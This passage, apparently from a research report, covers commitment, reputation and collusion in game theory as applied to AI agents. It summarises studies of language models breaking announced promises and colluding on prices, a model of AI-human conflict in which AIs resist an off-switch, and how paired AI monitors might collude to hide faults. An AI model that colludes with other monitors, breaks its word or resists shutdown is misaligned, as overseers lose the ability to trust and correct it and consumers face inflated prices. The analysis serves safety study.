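Now suppose Bob sees Ann's move on a screen that is right 99 percent of the time. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is then for both to play C, which gives Ann 4 again. No equilibrium has Ann certain to play S. If she were, Bob would know her move before he looked, so if the screen showed C, he would conclude that it was wrong and play S anyway. Ann could then get 6 by playing C, so she would not play S.

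The argument is the same if the screen is wrong one time in a million. It stops working only when errors are impossible, because a C on the screen then proves that Ann has played C. Ann's commitment fails here because Bob is already so sure what she will play that he ignores the screen.

### The reply

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, answered that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. In another equilibrium of the same game, Ann plays S 99 percent of the time and C 1 percent of the time. When the screen shows C, it is then equally likely to be right or wrong, so Bob is indifferent. He plays C in about 51 percent of these cases, just enough to cancel Ann's gain from switching to C. She earns 4.99 on average, almost the full value of the commitment.

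If the screen is wrong with probability ε, Ann plays S with probability 1 − ε in this equilibrium, and Bob answers a C on the screen with C with probability

1/(2 − 4ε).

This is a valid probability only if ε is at most 1/4. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria at many noise levels and found the same limit, which means the signal must be at least 75 percent accurate. With a 99 percent accurate signal, there is also a third equilibrium, in which Ann plays S 1 percent of the time and earns about 4.01.

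Bagwell's result requires Bob to be certain what Ann will do. Van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium requires him to expect her to cheat exactly as often as the screen fails. It also requires him to randomise at a precise rate, although he has nothing to gain from doing so. Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks this equilibrium. Bob would prefer the equilibrium in which both play C, because his payoff there is 4 instead of about 2.

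The precise randomising is unnecessary if Bob is really uncertain what type of leader Ann is. Suppose 5 percent of leaders always play S and 5 percent always play C, whatever their payoffs, and Bob can't tell them from ordinary leaders. Before looking, he then gives S a probability between 5 and 95 percent, whatever he thinks ordinary leaders do. A 99 percent accurate signal outweighs a starting belief at either end of that range, so he always matches what the screen shows. An ordinary leader now earns 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, so she plays S, and commitment works again despite the noisy signal.

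*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proved that in games with more than two players, for almost all payoffs, at least one of the outcomes possible with perfect observation remains possible when observation is slightly noisy, though not necessarily all of them do.

People don't behave as Bagwell's argument predicts. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had economics students play a very similar game for money, with a new partner each round. When the signal was wrong 1 percent of the time, 19 of 20 leaders chose S in the fifth and last round. When it was wrong 10 percent of the time, the number choosing S rose from 7 of 20 in the first round to 14 in the fifth. In a separate ten-round session with the same 10 percent error rate, 9 of 11 leaders chose S in each of the last three rounds. Followers mostly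 treated the signal as if it were the move itself, and leaders learned to rely on that.

Looking at Ann's move may also cost Bob some of his payoff. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including common models of competing firms, even a small cost of observing leaves the leader no better off than if nobody could see its move, because the follower won't bear that cost to confirm what it already expects. Commitment regains its value if the players are boundedly rational. Random choices again help in Bagwell's game. If looking costs Bob 0.05, then in one equilibrium Ann plays S 95 percent of the time, Bob looks half the time and otherwise plays S, and Ann earns 5 on average.

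### Reputation

Ann may also persuade others that she will play S by playing it repeatedly. Suppose she plays Bagwell's game 1,000 times, each time against a new Bob who moves at the same time as she does but has seen all her earlier moves. If it is common knowledge that she has the payoffs in the table, she will play C in the last round. Nothing she does in the second-to-last round can change that, so she plays C there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so she always plays C and averages 4.

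Now suppose each Bob thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Ann is a committed type that always plays S. A Bob who plays C must think Ann is at most 50 percent likely to play S. If she then plays S, the probability that she is the committed type at least doubles, because that type always plays S. After nine such rounds the probability is above 1/2, and every later Bob plays S. By always playing S, Ann gets 3 in at most nine rounds and 5 in all the others, an average of at least 4.98. She can always do this, so no equilibrium gives her less.

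Fudenberg and Levine proved the general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). They considered a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones. If the short-lived players give positive probability to the long-lived player being the committed type, then its payoff in every Nash equilibrium is above a bound that approaches the full commitment payoff as it becomes more patient.

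The key assumption is that the others have not ruled out the committed type. The exact probability they give it matters much less. If each Bob starts at one in a million, Ann needs at most 19 surprises instead of nine, but if every Bob starts at exactly zero, she can't persuade any of them, however often she plays S. Ann also has to know that they haven't ruled it out, and they have to see her record and update on it correctly. As in Rubinstein's game, a tiny departure from common knowledge reverses the prediction, but here it helps the player who wants to be believed.

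Noise does less damage to a reputation than to a single commitment, because each Bob can still learn something from what he sees, but it does limit how long the reputation lasts. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) explains that when others see only noisy signals of Ann's moves, she is tempted to cheat occasionally and let them blame the noise. If she is patient, her reputation can still earn her a high payoff overall, since the early rounds count for most of it, but the others eventually learn that she is not the committed type.

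### When both sides are patient

If Bob won't meet Ann again, he only has to predict her next move. Otherwise, he also has to consider how she might respond to his own move, and he may learn nothing about that from her record.

Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which Ann would like to be known for always playing T. If Bob answers T with L, each gets 10. If he answers with R, he gets 9 and Ann can lose, say, 7. Bob thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Ann is ordinary, a 10 percent chance that she always plays T, and a 10 percent chance that she is an enforcer, who plays T only as long as Bob alternates between L and R and otherwise punishes him forever. Alternating earns Bob 9.5 on average. Playing L every time would earn him 10 if Ann is not the enforcer but at most 1 if she is, for an average of no more than 9.1. In one equilibrium he therefore keeps alternating, and Ann averages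 1.5 instead of 10. This happens even though Bob is certain that she will play T every round, because he can't tell which type she is.

The result can fail even in a game with no conflict of interest. *Lecture 5* (Pei, 2023) presents an example by Cripps and Thomas that is equivalent to the joint project in good conditions with c = 0, played repeatedly by two equally patient agents. There is a small chance that Ann is a type that always joins. Joining never lowers Bob's payoff in the current round, yet in one equilibrium he stays out for a long time and Ann's average payoff is close to zero. During that time, an ordinary Ann stays out with a small probability each round, and doing so reveals that she is not the type that always joins. The two cooperate later if Bob is also out in that round, but both get nothing from then on if he has joined, so he waits. This equilibrium disappears if Bob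 also thinks Ann might be a type that chooses at random in every round, or if the two can renegotiate.

Chan showed that a reputation generally guarantees very little when the two players are equally patient. The exceptions are games in which the commitment is already the leader's best action whatever the other player does, and games in which the leader's best outcome is also the worst enforceable outcome for the other player. Bagwell's game is neither kind, so Ann's equilibrium payoff could be only slightly above 4. An AI service that deals briefly with many customers is closer to Levine and Fudenberg's case, while two AI systems that expect to bargain with each other for years are closer to Chan's.

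### Commitment races

If commitments do work, each side may hurry to commit first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worried about this happening with AIs that can modify themselves. The argument concerns consequentialists, meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone else's malicious behaviour led to their present options.

For example, Ann and Bob have to divide 100. Each can commit to demanding 70. If only one commits, the other accepts 30, because refusing would leave them with nothing. If neither commits, they split the money equally, and if both do, both get nothing. Let r be the probability that Bob commits before he sees what Ann has done. Ann gets 70(1 − r) on average if she commits and 30r + 50(1 − r) if she waits, so she should commit if r is below 0.4. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits 40 percent of the time.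 Both commit in 16 percent of cases, and each gets 42 on average, although both would get 50 if they could agree to wait.

Ann's demand works only if Bob learns of it before he commits to his own. This rewards committing early, when each side knows least about the other. Faster verification would leave less time for accidental clashes, but it would also make committing first more valuable. Bob could protect himself by being an agent that refuses such demands, as long as Ann knows this before she commits. If she finds out too late, they both get nothing.

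AI systems would also need a way to make such commitments credible. Sun, Crapis and colleagues (2023) observe that software agents already coordinate through cryptographic commitment devices, but that existing mechanisms have privacy and integrity problems, and that a mediator or user may manipulate them. Ann can use a cryptographic proof to show that she has bound herself, but she can't tell from the proof whether Bob has read it.

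### Bargaining between AIs and humans

Commitment is also central to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, in which the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a model of war from political science to AIs with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. Two sides compete for resources worth 1. War destroys a share d of them, and the winner takes the rest. If side A wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. These add up to less than 1, so there is always a division that both sides prefer to fighting. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, both prefer any division that gives each side more than 0.4.

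Goldstein gives three reasons why AIs and humans might fight anyway. One is that they may disagree about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division can give both that much. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Goldstein acknowledges that this uncertainty alone doesn't cause disagreement, because both sides could be equally unsure. The argument therefore also relies on AIs and humans analysing evidence differently, on human overconfidence and on bluffing.

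Another reason applies even if both sides agree on the odds. AIs are likely to become more powerful, and they may be unable to promise credibly that they won't use that power to renegotiate. Suppose resources are worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period settles who controls both. If humans would win 70 percent of the time now, war is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to them. If their chance of winning will fall to 10 percent by the second period, AIs could then reduce their share to 0.08. Even if the AIs gave up everything in the first period, humans would get only 1.08 in total, so they would rather fight now. Both sides would be better off if humans got 0.6 in each period, but the AIs can't commit to giving them the second share. If the humans' chance fell only to 20 percent, they could get up to 1.16 without fighting, and peace would be possible.

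Some agreements would shift power. If AIs accept an off-switch, they become weaker in every later negotiation, and if humans let AIs improve themselves, the AIs become stronger.

The third reason is about keeping a war limited. Human enemies have sometimes done this by respecting a border or sparing cities. Such limits are focal points, options that stand out and that agents choose because they expect others to choose them too. AIs might have no cities, civilians or territory, so there may be no obvious limit for both sides to observe. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is worthwhile if the other side is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Neither choice is risk-dominant at these payoffs, so a slight change in them could make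 either one risk-dominant.

The argument from shifting power is the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on mistaken beliefs. But it assumes that AIs can't bind their future selves, which optimists about merging and code-reading dispute. Those methods would help here only if humans could also verify the result.

### Do language models keep and believe promises?

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep promises that nothing enforces. They told nine models which action they and the other players had announced in a one-off game, then asked each model what it would actually do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases. They took 73 percent of opportunities to gain by doing so without hurting the group, compared with 38 percent of opportunities to gain at the group's expense. For most models, the written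 reasoning usually showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the announcements and told the models to maximise their own outcome, so the experiment doesn't show how often models break promises they have chosen to make.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models choose whether to keep their word. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, made an announcement and then acted. How often the models broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game where the lowest effort by any player sets everyone's reward, but did so 62 percent of the time in a game where one player has to volunteer. Across the games, GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15 to 97 percent and Llama-4-Maverick's from 10 to 99 percent.

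Agents did not always break their announcements to exploit others. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. Each diner does better individually by ordering the expensive dish, but each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Groups of Llama agents mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, and their payoff averaged 2.99.

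Llama did badly in mixed groups because it acted as if the other models' announcements were binding. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The gap lasted all ten rounds, although every agent saw what the others had announced and done. Reputation theory assumes that followers learn from such a record, but Llama did not learn enough to protect itself. When Claude and GPT played together, both at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish and rated each other as more trustworthy, but they still earned only 2 each.

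Newer models may behave differently, and the variation between games is a reason not to treat honesty as a fixed trait of a model. An honest agent may also be unable to do what it promises. *Empty Commitments (2026)* examines promises that rely on abilities an agent lacks in its deployment, such as memory that lasts beyond the current session. If Ann promises to join the project tomorrow but won't remember today's conversation, Bob needs to know about her memory as well as her intentions.

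## Can agents collude without reasoning about one another's beliefs?

Two AI monitors that check a single case together can collude only if each expects the other to keep quiet. If they check thousands of cases together, each can also respond to what the other did before. If developers trained them together by trial and error, they may have learned to keep quiet without expecting anything of each other. Economists have studied both repetition and learning, mostly as ways for competing firms to keep prices high.

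### Repeated play

Suppose Ann and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and see each other's moves. The discount factor δ is the weight each gives to the next round relative to the current one. It can also represent the probability of another round, so it is zero for agents that never meet again.

Under permanent punishment, both cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect forever. Cooperating forever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). Defecting earns 3 now and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when

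2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

Ann doesn't have to be sure that Bob plays this way. Let m be the probability that he always defects. If Ann opens with cooperation, she gets 2/(1 − δ) from a cooperative Bob and −1 from a defector. If she opens with defection, she gets 3 from a cooperative Bob and 0 from a defector. Opening with cooperation is at least as good when

(1 − m)(2/(1 − δ) − 3) ≥ m.

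At δ = 0.9, m can be as high as 17/18 (about 94 percent), compared with at most 1/2 at δ = 0.5. A patient agent has much to gain from a cooperative partner and loses only 1 by finding out whether it has one.

### Doubts about doubts

That calculation covers Ann's doubt about Bob, but not her doubt about whether Bob doubts her. *Robustness to incomplete information in repeated games* (Chassang and Takahashi, 2011) shows that doubt about the other agent's doubt can destroy cooperation even when agents tolerate a good deal of direct doubt about each other.

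In a version of their example, each round starts with a random number from 1 to 1,000. If the number is 1,000, Ann is so tempted to defect that she does so whatever Bob does. Otherwise the payoffs are the usual ones. Ann sees the number, while Bob sees either the number or the one below it, with equal probability.

When δ = 0.4, each agent cooperates only if the chance that the other defects is at most 25 percent. If Bob sees 999, the true number is equally likely to be 999 or 1,000, so he puts the chance that Ann will defect at 50 percent or more, and he defects too. If Ann sees 999, there is a 50 percent chance that Bob has also seen 999, so she defects. The same reasoning applies to every lower number, so they never cooperate, even though the temptation arises in only one round in 1,000. When δ = 0.6, each agent tolerates a chance of up to 2/3, so Bob still cooperates when he sees 999,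 and the chain of defections stops there.

Chassang and Takahashi proved that permanent punishment survives every sufficiently small doubt of this kind only if cooperation is risk-dominant once the value of future rounds is added to the current payoffs. With Ann and Bob's payoffs, that requires δ above 1/2.

An overseer can therefore make collusion less robust by increasing the loss an agent takes when it cooperates alone. That loss, currently 1, doesn't appear in the usual condition, δ ≥ 1/3. But at δ = 0.6, raising it above 2 would make permanent punishment fragile, even if the overseer changed nothing else.

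Selective punishment can work better than permanent punishment. Permanent punishment hurts the victim of a defection as much as the defector, so an agent that fears the other will defect has a reason to defect first. Under selective punishment, a lone defector must cooperate while the other defects. Suppose this lasts one round before both cooperate again, and they defect forever only if both defect at once. At δ = 0.4, if Bob cooperates, Ann gets a discounted total of 3.33 by cooperating and 3.13 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets 0.73 by cooperating, because she loses 1 now but gains 3 in the next round, and 0 by defecting. Cooperating is better for her either way, so she has reason to cooperate even if she doubts that Bob will.

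| Discount factor | Highest tolerable chance that the other always defects | Is permanent punishment robust? | Is selective punishment robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |

Selective punishment requires the defector to accept being exploited for a while, and the loss may be too large for it to accept. If cooperating alone gave a payoff of −3 instead of −1, permanent punishment would still be an equilibrium at δ = 0.5 if the agents had no doubts. But by Chassang and Takahashi's results, no strategy could then support cooperation robustly, and only permanent defection would be robust.

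If agents are very patient and public evidence shows clearly enough who did what, nearly every outcome that gives each agent more than it could secure alone is robust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this holds even without a common prior. But permanent defection is robust too, so the result doesn't predict that patient agents will collude. The result also assumes that private information about payoffs soon becomes public. If that information stays private, reputation can change the outcome.

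### When each agent keeps its own records

Ann and Bob have so far seen the same history. In practice, each agent may have only its own noisy evidence of what the other did, which economists call private monitoring. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) gives the example of a cartel whose members see only their own sales and must infer from them whether a rival has secretly cut prices.

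*Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya and Takahashi, 2010) uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma as above. If both agents see a public score after each round, it can be an equilibrium for both to defect for one round whenever the score is below zero. Now suppose each agent reads the score with a tiny private error. An agent whose reading is just above or just below zero thinks the other's reading is about equally likely to be on either side of zero. It therefore thinks the other is about equally likely to punish or not in both cases, so it has no reason to change its behaviour at zero, and the scheme fails however small the errors are.

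*Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) considers a more favourable case, in which an agent that reads a signal is almost certain that the other has read it the same way. Agents can then stay coordinated if their behaviour depends on only a limited number of recent signals. Two agents that read the same log, with rare transmission errors, are close to this case, while agents that separately grade each other's work on a continuous scale are closer to the case Sugaya and Takahashi study.

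Another solution is a strategy that makes beliefs irrelevant. In a belief-free equilibrium, each agent's plan is a best response whatever the other has observed. For example, suppose Ann cooperates with probability p if Bob cooperated in the last round and with probability q if he defected. By cooperating, Bob gives up 1 now, whatever Ann is doing, and gains 3(p − q) on average in the next round. He is indifferent when

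3δ(p − q) = 1.

At δ = 0.9, this holds if p is 0.95 and q is about 0.58. If both use this strategy, each averages 1.85 per round, close to the 2 from full cooperation. Bob is indifferent whatever Ann has seen, so he doesn't need to know what she saw. Sugaya and Takahashi proved that such equilibria survive small errors in private observation.

Heller shows that this indifference makes them unstable in another way. An agent that always defects also averages 1.85 against Ann's strategy. Two such agents get 0 against each other, while an agent using Ann's strategy gets less than 0 against them because it sometimes cooperates. So if a few agents in a population start always defecting, they do better than the rest, and defection spreads. Together with Sugaya and Takahashi's result, this suggests that defection is the only outcome of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that is robust to small changes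 in both observation and behaviour.

Exceptions arise when private signals are closely correlated or agents can communicate. Heller left open whether agents with independent errors and no communication could sustain stable cooperation by some other method. If they can't, cutting off communication would be a powerful way to prevent collusion. Repetition can also help the agents. *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games* (Sugaya and Yamamoto, 2020) constructs equilibria in which agents with noisy private signals gradually approach common knowledge of an unknown state.

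### Learning without a model of the rival

A pricing algorithm can reach high prices without any beliefs about its rivals. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, keeps a table of estimates of how much each action will earn in each situation. The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. After each action, it adjusts that action's estimate based on what it earned. The table may include rivals' past prices as part of the situation, but it contains nothing about what the rivals know or expect.

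Calvano and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in 2020, using a simulated market that later researchers have copied. In the two-firm version, each unit costs 1 to produce. If the firms compete only once, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. With 100 potential customers, each firm earns about 22 per period at the lower price and 34 at the higher one. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price can earn about 41, but only until its rival responds. The firms therefore face a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Given enough time, the Q-learning algorithms setting the firms' prices learned to charge more than the equilibrium price. They responded to a price cut with low prices of their own, then gradually returned to high ones.

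This behaviour requires some memory of past prices. Algorithms without that memory can't punish anyone, but their prices may stay high for a different reason. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a learner with no memory of past moves values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 0, because the other agent was also defecting when it last tried defecting. After each move, it adjusts its estimate for that move a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. Defecting once against a cooperator earns it 3 but raises its estimate for defecting only to 0.3. It would have to defect against a cooperator 11 times before defecting looked better than cooperating. If it rarely experiments, cooperation can last a long time without any threat of punishment. The ceilings from Bayes correlated equilibrium don't apply to this learner, because it could have earned more by always defecting.

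*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes Q-learning firms that keep prices high because they never learn the value of undercutting. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), by contrast, the learners converge under certain conditions on a strategy that responds to the last round. This strategy, called Pavlov, cooperates if both agents made the same move in that round and defects otherwise. With Ann and Bob's payoffs, Pavlov is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2.

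These results depend on the details of the algorithm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, cites studies in which Q-learners that experiment enough don't collude, and others in which collusion breaks down when algorithms move from their training environment to a market. It also notes little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Learning is also slow, although *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) presents more advanced algorithms that reach collusive prices much faster in some runs. The same paper discusses evidence from German petrol stations, where collusion took a couple of years to develop after pricing algorithms became widespread.

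### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit but did not mention collusion, describe demand or say that its competitor was an AI. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

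The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive options and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the one-period equilibrium, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above even the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The main findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a much later model, and with random noise, unequal demand and discounting of the future.

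These agents did think about their rivals. Of the 239 sentences in their plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such concerns affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of completed runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. When a rival cut its price, the agents also tended to lower theirs for several periods. This form of collusion therefore involves a first-order belief that the rival will retaliate. But neither agent needs to know what the other believes, because an agent can learn from the price history alone to expect retaliation.

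Later experiments show how much the result depends on the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measured how far prices rose above the competitive level with different numbers of patient language-model agents:

| Number of agents | Price increase |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Giving two agents unequal access to data reduced the increase from 22 to 7 percent, and pairing language models with Q-learners prevented sustained coordination. But Fish and colleagues found high prices even when the two firms used different pricing agents, so mixing systems is not a reliable safeguard. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), some agents sustained high prices even when the products were identical, where standard learning algorithms usually end up at competitive prices. This depended on how the seller had deployed its agent and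 which competitors it faced, so a regulator that checked only the prompt and the underlying model could miss the cause.

### High prices or collusion?

Researchers disagree about whether to call these results collusion. Fish and colleagues apply the term broadly, to any prices above the competitive level when learning algorithms produce them without human design. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also uses the word broadly, but cites work that distinguishes high prices from collusion, including Hartline's argument that some high prices arise because each firm independently fails to compete.

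The difference is whether an agent's restraint depends on its rival's response. The learner that needs 11 tries to discover the value of defecting is making a mistake that costs its owner money, and more experimentation would correct it. An agent that keeps prices high because it expects retaliation may be serving its owner well, in which case the owner has no reason to fix it. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) argues that GPT-4 agents choosing how much to produce colluded deliberately. Their average prices were 12 to 32 percent above equilibrium, although they had an accessible way to reach it. The retaliation and the replaced plans are good evidence that Fish and colleagues' agents followed a conditional strategy. But price wars came up in only 239 of about 88,000 sentences, so fear of them is probably only part of the explanation.

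### Coordinating on a bad outcome

Learning can also lead agents to coordinate against their own interests. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) compared Q-learners and language models in a simulated run on an investment fund. Each of thirty investors either redeems a share for a guaranteed payment of 1 or stays in. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who redeem, so staying is worth less when others leave.

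The strength of the economy, θ, ranges from 0 to 1. If the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay 1 to each investor who redeems, an investor who stays earns 2θ on average if nobody else redeems and about 1.31θ if everyone else does. Investors should therefore redeem whatever the others do if θ is below 0.5, and stay whatever the others do if it is above about 0.76. Between those values, everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria. The risk-dominant choice changes from redeeming to staying at about 0.56.

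When θ fixed the return exactly, the Q-learners behaved as if following risk dominance, although they had no beliefs about one another. The researchers then made the return random while keeping its average the same, so that an investor who stayed got nothing with probability 1 − θ and more otherwise. The Q-learners now redeemed even at many values of θ above 0.76. A single Q-learner with no other investors made a similar mistake, so strategic uncertainty was not the main cause. After a few bad results, the algorithm stops staying in and rarely gets the further results that would correct its low estimate of the return.

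This change did not affect the language models, but they disagreed more when selling costs were high. With low costs, agents built on OpenAI's o3-mini all switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.51. With the highest costs, they began switching at about 0.60, and some still redeemed at values up to about 0.85. The later *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand and colleagues, 2026) attributes such disagreements to different beliefs about what the others would do, even among identical models with identical instructions.

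Giving each language model its own noisy information about the economy made the models' beliefs more similar and led them to choose the same action. Small private errors prevent coordination in Sugaya and Takahashi's example, but here they help agents settle on one of two equilibria. The Q-learners did not respond to the noisy information in this way.

Anand and colleagues distinguish the Q-learners' runs from collusion over prices because the runs leave all the investors worse off. A developer who looks only for coordination that benefits the agents would miss this kind of failure.

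### Which predictions of collusion are fragile?

If two monitors are predicted to collude in a single case because each expects the other to, higher-order doubts seriously weaken the prediction. These doubts matter less if the monitors are patient, meet repeatedly and see the same record, because selective punishment can then make cooperation the best choice whatever each believes about the other. If each monitor has only its own noisy impression of the other's behaviour, a prediction of collusion needs to specify a strategy that still works despite those errors.

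Doubts about how agents reason about one another's beliefs don't apply to habits the agents acquired in training. Predictions about monitors trained together depend instead on how much the monitors experimented, which partners they had in training, and whether deployment resembles training.

A developer could investigate by replacing one of the two monitors with a program that reports every fault. If the remaining monitor still overlooks faults after many cases, its silence doesn't depend on its partner's cooperation, and separating the pair won't help. If it starts reporting faults, its silence probably depended on that cooperation, and the developer could try changing partners often or hiding past results from the monitors.

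## How well do language models track what other agents know?

Rubinstein's argument requires Ann to work out what Bob knows about what she knows, and to base her decision on the answer. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs to others. A language model has literal theory of mind if it correctly answers questions about what others believe, and functional theory of mind if it uses those beliefs to choose its actions. Most tests have measured literal theory of mind, although predictions about coordination depend on the functional kind.

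### Questions about nested beliefs

The older tests ask questions about short stories, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. Models score very well on several of them. Street and colleagues reported that models matched adults on one. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 reconstruct each character's perspective in turn, and the models scored 100 percent on another test, Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM goes up to fourth-order beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is.

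*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of these questions are easier than they look. If all four characters watch the cake's last move together, that one event is enough to answer the question. The question is harder if Amy and Ben see the cake go into a cupboard, Ben leaves, and Amy then sees it move to the fridge. Amy's own belief comes from the second event, and her belief about Ben's belief comes from the first. Only 2.5 percent of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions depend on four separate events. For 85 percent of the fourth-order questions, the right answer is also the answer to a shallower question or the object's real location. Hi-ToM also includes each of its 600 questions twice, and for 138 of them the two copies have different official answers.

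You et al. then wrote 1,000 questions in which each level of belief depends on a separate event. They gave the questions to four current models, which had to answer immediately.

| Order of belief | Average of four models | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| First | 73.5% | 92.0% |
| Second | 44.6% | 62.0% |
| Third | 43.6% | 58.5% |
| Fourth | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Fifth | 21.9% | 36.0% |

With extended thinking on, average accuracy rose to about 60 percent on fourth-order questions and 58 percent on fifth-order ones. People got about 9 percent of these questions right, but they had to answer from memory.

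When models were wrong, they often gave the correct answer to a question with fewer nested beliefs. For instance, a model asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is may give the place where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is. Such errors made up three-quarters of the wrong fourth-order answers from Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model whose internal workings the researchers could examine.

These results are more relevant to the electronic mail game than the older scores are, because each further level of knowledge in that game also depends on a separate message. But they don't set a firm limit on what an agent can do. In another experiment, the model only had to list who saw each event and who knew about it, and an ordinary program worked out the nested beliefs from that list. With extended thinking, accuracy rose to 83 percent at the fourth order and 86 percent at the fifth. An agent that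 can write and run code could use the same method.

### Using beliefs to act

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of theory of mind on the same tasks. Small teams of agents had to move and adjust objects in a simulated house. Each agent could enter only some rooms, had private information, and could send only a few messages. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they had all the information, so that failures would reflect poor handling of who knew what.

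On the hard set, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although they answered 45 percent of questions about one another's knowledge correctly. A manual check of 40 failures traced 37 to problems in sharing or using knowledge. In one, an agent opened a fridge but never told the teammates who needed to know. In another, the only agent that knew which table to use sent its first message to a teammate who couldn't receive it.

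The hard set exaggerates the gap between knowing and acting, because the researchers generated it mainly from examples of tasks that models had failed to complete. On the standard set, the gap was sometimes reversed. Gemini Flash, for example, succeeded in 42.5 percent of attempts but answered only 27.5 percent of the belief questions correctly. The experiment is good evidence that a score on belief questions doesn't predict how well agents will coordinate, but weaker evidence that models generally know more than they use.

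### Picking the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much simpler coordination game that depends directly on who knows what. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. They win if they pick the same word without communicating. In one example, a tailor and a surgeon receive the words "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

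The best choice depends on whether the players know each other's professions. If both do, "stitches" stands out because it relates to both professions. If only the tailor knows the other's profession, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so both should pick "scalpel". If neither knows, a word connected with either profession is a poor choice, and the researchers expected both players to pick the unrelated word, "bicycle".

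They ran ten pairs of professions under each of these three conditions, with each of three prompts. One prompt asked the model to answer immediately, another to think step by step, and the third to think about what each player knew about the other. That made 90 games for each of 14 models, or 1,260 in total.

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
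|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Stitches | Nearly always matched on it | Matched on it less than half the time |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | Nearly always matched on it | Matched on it about 20–30% of the time |
| Neither | Bicycle | Struggled without the prompt about knowledge | 10–30% with that prompt, almost never without it |

Most models did better than chance when only one player knew the other's profession. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word about 6 percent of the time. But the surgeon can choose that word in this condition just by favouring its own profession. The tailor has to consider that the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's profession, and most failures occurred because the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches" instead of the expected word.

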